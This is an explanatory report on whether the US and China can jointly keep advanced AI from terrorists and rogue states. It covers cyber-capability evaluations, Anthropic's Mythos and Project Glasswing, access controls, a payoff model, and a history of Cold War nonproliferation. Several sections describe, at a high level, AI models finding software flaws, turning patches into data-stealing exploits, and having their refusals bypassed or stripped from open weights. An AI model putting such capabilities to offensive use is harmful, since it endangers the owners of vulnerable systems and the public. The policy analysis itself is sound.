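# US–China cooperation to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states

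## What is to be denied, and to whom

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each treats the other's progress as a security problem. But a terrorist group, criminal gang or hostile government could use an American or a Chinese model against either country. Since the spring of 2026, officials from the two countries have discussed whether they can reduce that danger together while continuing to compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War, when they cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons while aiming thousands of their own at each other.

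That cooperation was called nonproliferation, which means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading to actors that lack it. Nuclear nonproliferation rests largely on controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to count. AI has no single equivalent. A government or company could withhold anything from a model's weights, the file of numbers produced by training, to time on a rented server, and each choice would stop different people.

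### The capability

Most of the worry is about frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in spring may be ordinary by winter, but it can still do just as much harm.

Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to do harm that comes from using AI. It depends on the actor as well as the model. An intelligence service with its own hackers may only gain speed, while a gang with none may gain an ability it never had. A test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives indirect evidence of uplift in hacking. Software makers publish security fixes before most users have installed them, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. This used to take a lot of time and expertise. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 did it without human help for six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, and built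 web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The evidence is indirect because Epoch tested the model alone and did not compare people with and without it. Epoch also ran the test offline and could not repeat the result against Chrome.

### The third parties

A third party here is any actor other than the American and Chinese governments and the two countries' AI developers. Some are non-state actors, meaning people or groups that act without a government's authority. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a Brookings Institution interview, Hass and Chan name terrorist groups and criminal networks as examples.

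Other third parties are governments. American officials have long used the phrase "rogue state" for governments they accuse of defying international rules. In the 1990s the Clinton administration applied it to Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Cuba. Today it usually means North Korea and Iran. It is a policy label with no agreed legal definition, and China does not use it for either country.

American lists of dangerous states can include China. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, names China alongside Iran, North Korea and Russia as a source of state-sponsored cyberattacks. Terrorists and rogue states therefore need separate treatment. Beijing may well regard the terrorist groups as enemies too, but to join an agreement about rogue states it would have to accept Washington's view of which governments are dangerous,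 and China's own place in that view is uncertain.

### Forms of denial

Denying AI to terrorists and rogue states can mean four things. A developer can keep a model's weights to itself, limit who may use the model on its servers, or block dangerous outputs. A government can restrict access to the chips and computing services that models run on.

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and gives customers access only through an interface it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the benefits of publication: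 users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their needs and do safety research that requires the weights. But publication is irreversible. People can copy the weights, pass them on, remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring its use. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, which makes a laboratory's computer security part of nonproliferation.

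A developer that keeps its model's weights private can choose its customers. It can check identities, ban users and reserve some abilities for people with a good reason to want them. Anthropic has done this since October 2026 through three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that fits their work and, once approved, have fewer hacking-related requests blocked. These controls depend on the developer knowing who its customers are, so someone with a false identity or a borrowed account can bypass them without attacking the model.

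Blocking outputs restricts what a model will answer rather than who can use it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and on hosted models they add classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content. Hacking is a hard case because a defender testing a system and a criminal breaking into it may ask for the same thing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) encountered this problem when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that simply required it to build working attacks on software. Z.ai's safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards on the American models in the test.

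Those results came from prompting alone. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing requests, and the classifiers are not included in the download. As AISI point out, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. Two of the four forms of denial therefore depend on the decision whether to release the weights.

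A government can forbid the export of advanced AI chips, and it could require companies that rent out computing power to turn certain customers away. Chip controls are a plausible tool against a hostile government's AI program but a poor one against a terrorist cell with a downloaded model. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, so export controls can hold back a state that wants to build its own. Using a finished model takes far fewer. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack on a company network at roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A small group buying so little computing power looks like any other customer.

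### Where American and Chinese models stand

American companies lead Chinese ones in advanced AI. In a comparison by Epoch AI that begins in 2023, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and finds a shorter gap. It ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the strongest model publicly available on December 3, 2026. To measure the gap, it takes an open-weight model's score and looks back to the day when a closed, publicly available model first reached that score. That day was 93 days back for the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days back for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

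The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the true American lead may be longer. For nonproliferation, though, the ranking of open-weight models matters at least as much as the overall lead. The strongest model that anyone can download is Chinese, and American rules about American weights do not apply to it.

On cyberattack skills the lag appears to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails the closed frontier by six to seven months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, while the leading American models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and the figures predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. AISI tested earlier models and found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten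 through most of 2025.

Headlines about the gap between American and Chinese AI have swung more widely than measurements of it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the top American models at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a web page that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Both reports can be right, because a model may match its rivals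 at web design and trail them at hacking. Kimi K3 could still do harm, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Defenders need to know the gap in time, however, and a percentage is hard to convert. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 8 percent below Fable 5.2, which corresponds to three months.

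AI development is also less concentrated in China than in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, competing at the frontier with mostly closed models. China has dozens of developers, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul considers this larger number of developers a strength for China in the race, but it would also make them harder for the Chinese government to restrain, if it wanted to. Computing power is concentrated in the United States. By a count that Bogaart and colleagues report, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

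### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Until 2026, mostly specialists discussed the misuse of AI by third parties. That changed after April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not make generally available. Anthropic reported that in the preceding weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine.

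Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its cyber skills to its strength in coding and reasoning. This makes selective denial difficult, because the same abilities make such a model both worth selling and dangerous.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. It also pledged up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic assumed this advantage would be temporary, and it was right. By October, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was within five points of Mythos Preview on the cyber index that Mantell and Stewart cite. On that measure, restricting access to Mythos gave defenders about half a year.

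Alarm spread quickly from software companies to finance ministries. Banks rushed to repair their systems, and officials warned that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt markets (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The US Treasury worked with the country's eleven largest banks on fixes. It was also preparing President Donald Trump's May 14–15 visit to President Xi Jinping in Beijing, and AI was added to the agenda. During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned protocol on misuse of AI by non-state actors.

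China's interest in the subject developed differently. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, writes that Beijing at first saw Mythos as American hype or a pretext to restrict Chinese access. Beijing then began to worry, in Lee's account, that Chinese telecoms and logistics networks would be vulnerable to a tool that China's own defenders could not use. Lee attributes at least part of the momentum of the pre-summit talks to Mythos's release. This is an informed interpretation of Chinese motives, not a statement by the Chinese government, but it fits the timing.

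Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as the summit. Track II talks are unofficial and involve experts and former officials, who can explore ideas more freely because they cannot commit anyone to them. Participants in both must consider what should be denied and to whom.

One question is whether the two countries share an interest here. Chan argues in the interview that they do, because both are potential targets, and that practical steps would not require broad trust or compromise on national interests. Still, the two governments may weigh a common danger differently, and a government can dislike a threat but care more about its rival's gains. The announcement that raised the alarm over Mythos also called for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

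The other question is whether the two governments can act on such an interest. Several of the available controls work only on models whose weights stay private, but China is strongest in models whose weights are public. The United States already uses chip controls against China. The answers may well be different for a terrorist group than for North Korea.

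## When rivals gain by denying a technology to others

Political scientists have long studied the suppliers of dangerous technology. Some governments that could build nuclear weapons helped others get them, while the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop their spread even though they were enemies. Political scientists explain these choices by looking at whom a new owner would threaten and whether one supplier's refusal would achieve anything without the other's.

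### Why states help others get the bomb

France helped Israel develop nuclear weapons between 1959 and 1965, and by most accounts Israel had built its first weapon by 1967. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig calls such help "sensitive nuclear assistance". According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of his work, the term covers government-backed transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material and the facilities to make that material.

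Using a new data set of transfers, Kroenig (2009) found in *Exporting the Bomb* that a supplier's strategic position mattered most in whether it gave other states nuclear help. He found no support for economic explanations, though many analysts had assumed that governments gave this help for money.

Kroenig (2010), a later summary of the argument, explains why. It counts a state as powerful relative to a possible recipient if the state could invade that recipient. A powerful state loses a lot when the recipient gets the bomb, because it can no longer intervene there safely or make credible threats, and its protection is worth less to allies that can protect themselves. A weak state has none of these advantages to lose, and may benefit if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival. Kroenig therefore expects help to be more likely when the supplier is weak relative to the recipient, when the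 two share an enemy, and when the supplier does not rely on a superpower for its security. France fits well, because it and Israel shared an enemy in Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt, and France could resist American pressure.

Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* that such transfers were an important cause of proliferation, so refusing to help seems to matter. But the logic also implies that a supplier may tolerate or even welcome a dangerous third party that mainly threatens the supplier's rival. Kroenig used this to explain why Russia and China were slow to press Iran. AI differs in that a developer that publishes a model's weights gives them to its own enemies too, whereas France chose its recipient.

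### Why the superpowers colluded

Kroenig's theory explains why a superpower would oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, but not why it would need its main enemy's help. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) offers a game-theoretic explanation. Coe and Vaynman argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was both a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, and a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Scholars had usually seen it as one or the other. Most states would rather go without nuclear weapons than live in a world full of nuclear states, so they comply willingly if they expect others to. A few want the bomb regardless and have to be coerced. This was feasible for the superpowers only because there were few such holdouts, and they had to cooperate so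 that neither could exploit the other's restraint.

In a roundtable review of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Coe argues that if Washington had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, Moscow would have let its own friends do the same. Neither would have gained much on balance, and both would have lost influence over allies that could then defend themselves. President John F. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviets for help with a bomb.

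Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against historical documents and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and both supported the theory. Coe reports in the roundtable that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed nuclear weapons for every state it suspected of being interested in them or able to build them.

Scholars disagree more about why the superpowers colluded than about whether they did. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to trouble with newly nuclear-armed allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. Miller replies in the same roundtable that China's first test, in 1964, changed American policy and France's did not. Coe counters that Kennedy had begun to tighten policy in 1961. Leopoldo Nuti, a contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts that either ally was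 decisive. By the 1960s the Soviet Union could strike American territory, and both superpowers wanted to stabilize Europe, above all by keeping West Germany from getting the bomb. Nuti sees nonproliferation as partly a product of that wider settlement, and notes that both governments relaxed their nonproliferation efforts when something else mattered more. Moscow, for example, did not criticize India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China.

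If Coe and Vaynman are right, the United States and China can collude to keep AI from others as long as its spread hurts them both. If Nuti is right, they may first need to settle some of their larger quarrels, which they have not done. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, asked whether China would want to collude with Washington as the Soviet Union had. A January 2026 Quincy Institute brief was discouraging about nuclear weapons, describing Russia and China as spoilers of sanctions they had once supported.

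Collusion was only one of Washington's methods. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) describes a continuous American effort since 1945 to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. Washington applied these measures to friends as well as enemies, to protect itself from attack and keep its freedom of action. Nuti thinks this account makes American policy look more consistent than it was. Still, the account explains why a leading power might try to deny a technology to others even without its rival's help.

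### When restraint pays

A simple model combines these arguments. A supplier can release a dangerous capability or hold it back. Releasing it brings a gain, *b*, such as revenue or influence. If a third party obtains the capability, the supplier suffers harm, *H*. Even if the supplier holds it back, the third party may obtain it through theft, from another supplier or by its own efforts. The supplier estimates the probability of this as *p*.

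If the supplier releases the capability, the third party has it for certain, and the supplier ends up with *b* − *H*. If the supplier holds back, its expected result is −*pH*. Holding back is therefore better only when

(1 − *p*)*H* > *b*.

The left side is the harm the supplier can expect to prevent by holding back. The three cases below all set *b* at 3. The numbers are illustrative.

| Third party | *H* | *p* | (1 − *p*)*H* | Does restraint pay? |
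| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A terrorist group that threatens both suppliers | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | Yes |
| A state that threatens only the rival | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Anyone, once the capability is widely copied | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | No |

Restraint fails for different reasons in the last two cases. The state that threatens only the rival does the supplier little harm. Even if that state could not get the capability elsewhere, the supplier would give up a gain of 3 to prevent only 1 unit of harm, so better controls would not give the supplier a reason to hold back. The widely copied capability is as dangerous to the supplier as in the terrorist case, but holding back prevents little of that harm. Better controls could help in this case if they came early enough to keep *p* low.

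The two suppliers could still make a deal over the state that threatens only one of them. Suppose the threatened rival would suffer harm of 10. By holding back, the other supplier gives up a gain of 3 but avoids 0.8 of harm, a net loss of 2.2, and it reduces the rival's harm by 8. Both would be better off if the rival offered a concession worth between 2.2 and 8 in return.

If each had a friend that threatened only the other, they could also agree that neither would arm its friend. Each would gain 2.2 by arming its own friend and lose 8 if the other did the same, so both would end up 5.8 worse off than if neither did. This is close to Coe's account of why the superpowers stopped arming their friends. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does. A one-time promise would not hold, so each side needs a way to detect cheating and respond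 to it.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon identifies a further problem. Governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a cheater has more to lose. But the terms will also last longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. Washington and Beijing could haggle for years over a deal that would help them both, and with AI, *p* may rise in the meantime.

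### Why each supplier watches the other

Terrorists are an easier case because neither supplier wants to release the capability if the other holds back. But each still depends on the other's choice. Suppose a release by either supplier would give the group the capability. With *b* = 3, *H* = 10 and *p* = 0.2 when neither releases it, the results are as follows, with supplier A's first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
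| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | −2, −2 | −10, −7 |
| A releases | −7, −10 | −7, −7 |

If B holds back, A prefers −2 to −7 and holds back too. If B releases the capability, *p* rises to 1 for A. The group will then have it whatever A does, so A does better to release it too, taking the gain and ending up with −7 instead of −10. The same holds if B's release raises *p* to any level above 0.7. Joint restraint is stable, but so is the worse outcome in which both release because each expects the other to.

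Restraint can be A's better choice even if A is not certain that B will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, restraint gives A an expected result of −2*q* − 10(1 − *q*), while release gives −7, so restraint is better when *q* is above 37.5 percent. Information about B's plans can therefore change A's choice even without a binding treaty.

More suppliers make this harder. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that coordination gets harder as AI development spreads geographically. In the model, the difficulty can grow quickly. With five suppliers deciding independently, each would have to think each of the others about 78 percent likely to hold back before doing so itself. An agreement between Washington and Beijing therefore depends on whether each government can ensure that its own companies hold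 back.

### Relative gains

So far we have assumed that each supplier cares only about its own results. Realist scholars of international relations object that rivals also care about who gains more, because either may later use an advantage against the other. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that a state may refuse a beneficial agreement if its partner would benefit more.

The model can include this worry by counting each unit of harm to the rival as a gain of *r* units for the supplier. A terrorist attack that does 10 units of harm to each country then counts as a loss of only 10 − 10*r* for the supplier. With the earlier figures, the supplier still does better by showing restraint as long as *r* is below 0.625, so even a quite hostile supplier can want to keep the capability from terrorists. But the state that threatens only the rival does 1 unit of harm to the supplier and 10 to the rival,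 so once *r* passes 0.1 the supplier would help that state without getting anything in return. Kroenig's suppliers, who help the enemies of their enemies, behave in much this way.

Critics of the relative-gains argument made two well-known replies in 1991. Duncan Snidal showed that the worry matters most when only two states count. With more, a state that turns down good deals falls behind others that accept them. This offers little reassurance about AI, because two countries make nearly all the leading models. Robert Powell argued that relative gains obstruct cooperation when a state could turn its advantage into a military threat. His reply is more helpful here, because keeping a hacking tool from a criminal gang gives neither government a new weapon against the other. However, a deal that required them to share details of software flaws might give them one.

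An agreement can also hurt one side more than the other. China is strongest in open-weight models, so a rule against publishing weights would probably hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. Beijing could reject that rule even if it shared the fear of terrorists using advanced AI.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and its critics

The best-known attempt to apply nuclear nonproliferation to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that rival states can deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, because states respond to threats. It considers "rogue actors" less predictable, so it argues that governments should limit what they are able to do.

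Under the proposal, governments would treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", tracking them and stopping smuggling. Developers would protect model weights from theft and leaks, build safeguards into their models, and check who their customers are. The argument relies on the claim that attackers often have the advantage, which means *H* is large in the model. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread, and power grids and water systems may run unpatched software for years.

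Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to cooperate on keeping advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states out of self-preservation. They note that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and helped secure Russia's nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. They suggest that if Washington treated chips like fissile material, Beijing might do the same. They also accept that China will have powerful AI. They want laboratories to be secure against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but consider security against a superpower implausible, partly because it would drive out the many Chinese researchers at American companies. They think the public release of a model that could help people build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than its theft by a rival government.

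Shared interest is a convincing reason for the United States and China to keep AI from terrorists, but Hendrycks and colleagues also count "small pariah states" as rogue actors. Self-preservation alone would not persuade Beijing to deny AI to a state that mainly threatens the United States. In the model, persuading Beijing to do so requires a concession.

The main criticism of this approach concerns *p*. The month after the strategy appeared, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, published *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner accepts that AI could help people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, but thinks that trying to deny it to them is unrealistic and could lead to authoritarian controls. Toner would instead use "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to strengthen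 defenses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and could be partly enforced only because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, worry that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

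Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that AI has a physical bottleneck too. A model's performance depends heavily on computing power, and few companies can make the chips. This argument is good for training frontier models but weaker for published models, which take much less computing power to run than to train. Mythos also supports the critics' case, since restricting it gave defenders only about half a year.

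Hendrycks and colleagues do not regard nonproliferation as a permanent solution. Like Toner, they want to use the time it provides to make infrastructure more resilient. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard governments should try to extend that time. If *p* will approach 1 within months, the *H* in the model should include only the harm that a supplier prevents during those months. A six-month delay may greatly help a bank that repairs its software in that time, but do little for a water company that does not.

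## How Washington and Moscow cooperated against nuclear proliferation

The Soviet Union helped China build nuclear weapons before working with the United States to stop their spread. Helping China went badly for Moscow, and China became the first country against which American officials hoped the two superpowers might act together.

### Soviet help to China

In 1954 Nikita Khrushchev was competing for power in Moscow after Joseph Stalin's death and wanted the support of the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) argues from Chinese archives that this was why Khrushchev agreed to help China with civilian nuclear energy. The Soviet Union built China a research reactor, prospected for uranium with Chinese teams and trained Chinese scientists. Mao intended from the start to base a weapons program on this help. In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt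 to remove him, and Mao quickly backed him. That October the Soviet government agreed to help with the weapons themselves, including uranium enrichment, warhead design and missiles, and promised a model bomb for teaching.

Relations soured within a year. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to handle nuclear weapons responsibly. China also failed to hand over a captured American missile that the Soviets wanted to study.

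On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it would not yet send a sample bomb or the design data. The Soviets were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with the United States and Britain, and said they feared the talks would collapse if the West learned of the transfer (Wilson Center, *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959). They offered to keep helping China's nuclear industry and to decide about the bomb later. Shen and Xia see the refusal mainly as retaliation for China's conduct. By August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home.

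By then China had much of what it needed. Projects stalled for lack of equipment and expertise, but China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that the cutoff may have slowed the program considerably and strengthened Mao's resolve. Their account complicates Kroenig's theory that a state's strategic position explains whether it gives nuclear help, since Khrushchev armed a powerful neighbor largely to secure his power at home.

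### Harriman's soundings in Moscow

President Kennedy saw an opportunity in the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. In January 1963 he told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a test-ban treaty was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, according to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The next day W. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to Kennedy that the two superpowers could together "compel China to stop nuclear development". *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) recounts that Harriman thought this cooperation could be based on a shared fear of Chinese and German nuclear weapons.

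American military chiefs reported in April that it was unrealistic for the United States to use force on its own against China, but Soviet cooperation might make the Chinese give in quickly. In May Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested a private exchange about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin refused and complained about the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members, including West Germany, would jointly own and crew. At a White House meeting in June, the head of the American arms control agency, William Foster, said that with Soviet help the Chinese "could be handled", even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, presumes Foster meant a bombing.

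Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. In his July 18 *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that the Soviets had brushed off talk of nonproliferation several times. He expected them to bring up the Multilateral Force and American nuclear weapons in Europe if he pressed them. Khrushchev denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that the bomb would make Beijing more restrained. In 1959 he had similarly told his American escort that one bomb did not make a great power, according to a US analysis published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Burr and Richelson think that discussing action against a fellow socialist country would have been too politically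 damaging for Khrushchev, however bad relations had become.

Harriman suspected that Khrushchev had another plan, which was to get nearly every country to join the test ban so that China, if it refused, would look isolated to the developing countries whose support it wanted. The treaty, signed that August, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and China refused to join. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that a nonproliferation agreement would also make China's political position harder. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in December that China accounted for 95 percent of American interest in such an agreement.

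The Soviet Union would not join the United States in acting against China, an ally it had fallen out with, but it would support a general rule that put pressure on China. This distinction between targeting a named ally and supporting a general rule may matter for any agreement about rogue states. The pressure did not stop China from carrying out a nuclear test in October 1964. A month before the test, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers again discussed acting jointly with Moscow.

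### The quarrel over West Germany

The idea of a nonproliferation treaty came from Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons. In 1958 it proposed at the United Nations that countries with the bomb should not give it to others (Hunt, 2013, *Into the Bargain*), and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement. The superpowers found this principle easy to accept because both had generally followed it since the start of the nuclear age. But by around 1960 both had begun to weaken the policy, the Soviet Union through its promise to China and the United States through its plans for NATO (Selezneva, 2025, *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*).

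Washington and Moscow disagreed about whether sharing a nuclear weapon within an alliance counted as giving it away. American officials hoped the Multilateral Force would give West Germany enough of a voice in nuclear matters that it would not want its own bomb. The Soviets, who had lost more than 20 million people in the war with Germany, saw it as a first step toward a German bomb. The American draft treaty of August 1965 would have allowed a shared force as long as it did not add another power that could use nuclear weapons independently. The Soviet draft, a month later, would have barred West Germany from any part in owning, controlling or using nuclear weapons. The dispute delayed the treaty's first two articles for more than a year.

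Compromise became easier for Washington when Johnson stopped pressing the allies at the end of 1964 to accept the Multilateral Force, which had little support among them. China's test also helped by making a treaty more urgent. In November 1964, Foster warned that other governments would face growing pressure at home to start their own nuclear programs.

In the fall of 1966 Rusk and Gromyko agreed that the treaty would list what it prohibited and not address anything else, but they still had to settle the wording. In November Foster told his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, that the United States could hardly accept language about transfers to a group of states or a military alliance, according to the Wilson Center's *Concerning Roshchin's Conversation with Foster on November 17, 1966* (1966). The final text, reprinted by NATO (2000), bans transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which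 covers an alliance without naming one.

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with nuclear weapons promise not to hand over the weapons or control of them, and not to help any country without them to make or acquire them. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, make or seek help in making them. In April 1967 American officials gave their allies written answers on what the treaty would mean for NATO. They also showed the answers to the Soviets, who did not object.

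| Arrangement in Europe | American reading of the treaty |
| --- | --- |
| A nuclear force owned jointly by NATO members | Prohibited |
| American bombs on allied soil, under American control, for allied aircraft to carry in a war | Not covered unless the allies decide to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply |
| Consultation among allies on nuclear planning | Not covered |
| A future European federation inheriting French or British weapons | Allowed |

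In negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States gave up the option of making West Germany a part-owner of nuclear weapons. It gave up little, because that plan was already failing by 1966. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to allied nuclear planning and to American bombs in Europe in exchange for a ban on German ownership, which it wanted more. Alberque (2017) concludes from the historical record that the two governments worked closely to make the treaty's text compatible with NATO's arrangements. Russian officials have since accused NATO of violating the treaty through those arrangements.

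Much of the burden of the compromise fell on West Germany. It had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954, and now the United States, its main ally, wanted it to make a permanent promise to the Soviet Union, its main enemy. An American briefing paper, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (National Security Archive, 1967), traced German unease to a reluctance to give up access to the bomb forever without progress toward reunification. An official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 1967) admitted that Washington's earlier "staunch and forthright support" of German interests had become a problem.

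### From identical drafts to signature

Negotiators did the detailed work in Geneva, where the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired a disarmament committee of eighteen countries. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, and George Bunn, an American lawyer, settled the scope of inspections during a hike around Lake Geneva, according to William Potter and Sarah Bidgood's *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* in War on the Rocks. Timerbaev later credited their "deep mutual trust" with resolving several problems.

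On August 24, 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with Article III, on inspections, left blank. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect civilian nuclear plants in every country without the bomb, and did not want American allies to inspect themselves. West Germany, Italy and their partners already had a European inspection system, Euratom, and did not want foreign inspectors to replace it. According to an official history released by the State Department, the Soviet Union offered a compromise that September, and West Germany, Italy and Japan then objected. The final text allowed countries to negotiate inspections with the IAEA individually or as a group, which let Euratom keep a role. The American and British governments also offered to open their own civilian plants, to answer complaints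 that inspections would burden only their commercial competitors.

Other countries then won changes to the draft. The final treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, committed the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and provided for regular conferences to review how it was working. These were the main elements of the grand bargain that Coe and Vaynman describe alongside the superpower cartel.

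The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 59 other countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 1, 1968. More than half a million American troops were then in Vietnam, fighting forces that the Soviet Union was helping to arm. According to a State Department summary, the Soviet leaders' hostility to the war had damaged a relationship from which Washington already expected little. After Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia that August, the US Senate delayed its approval of the treaty until March 1969. The treaty took effect a year later.

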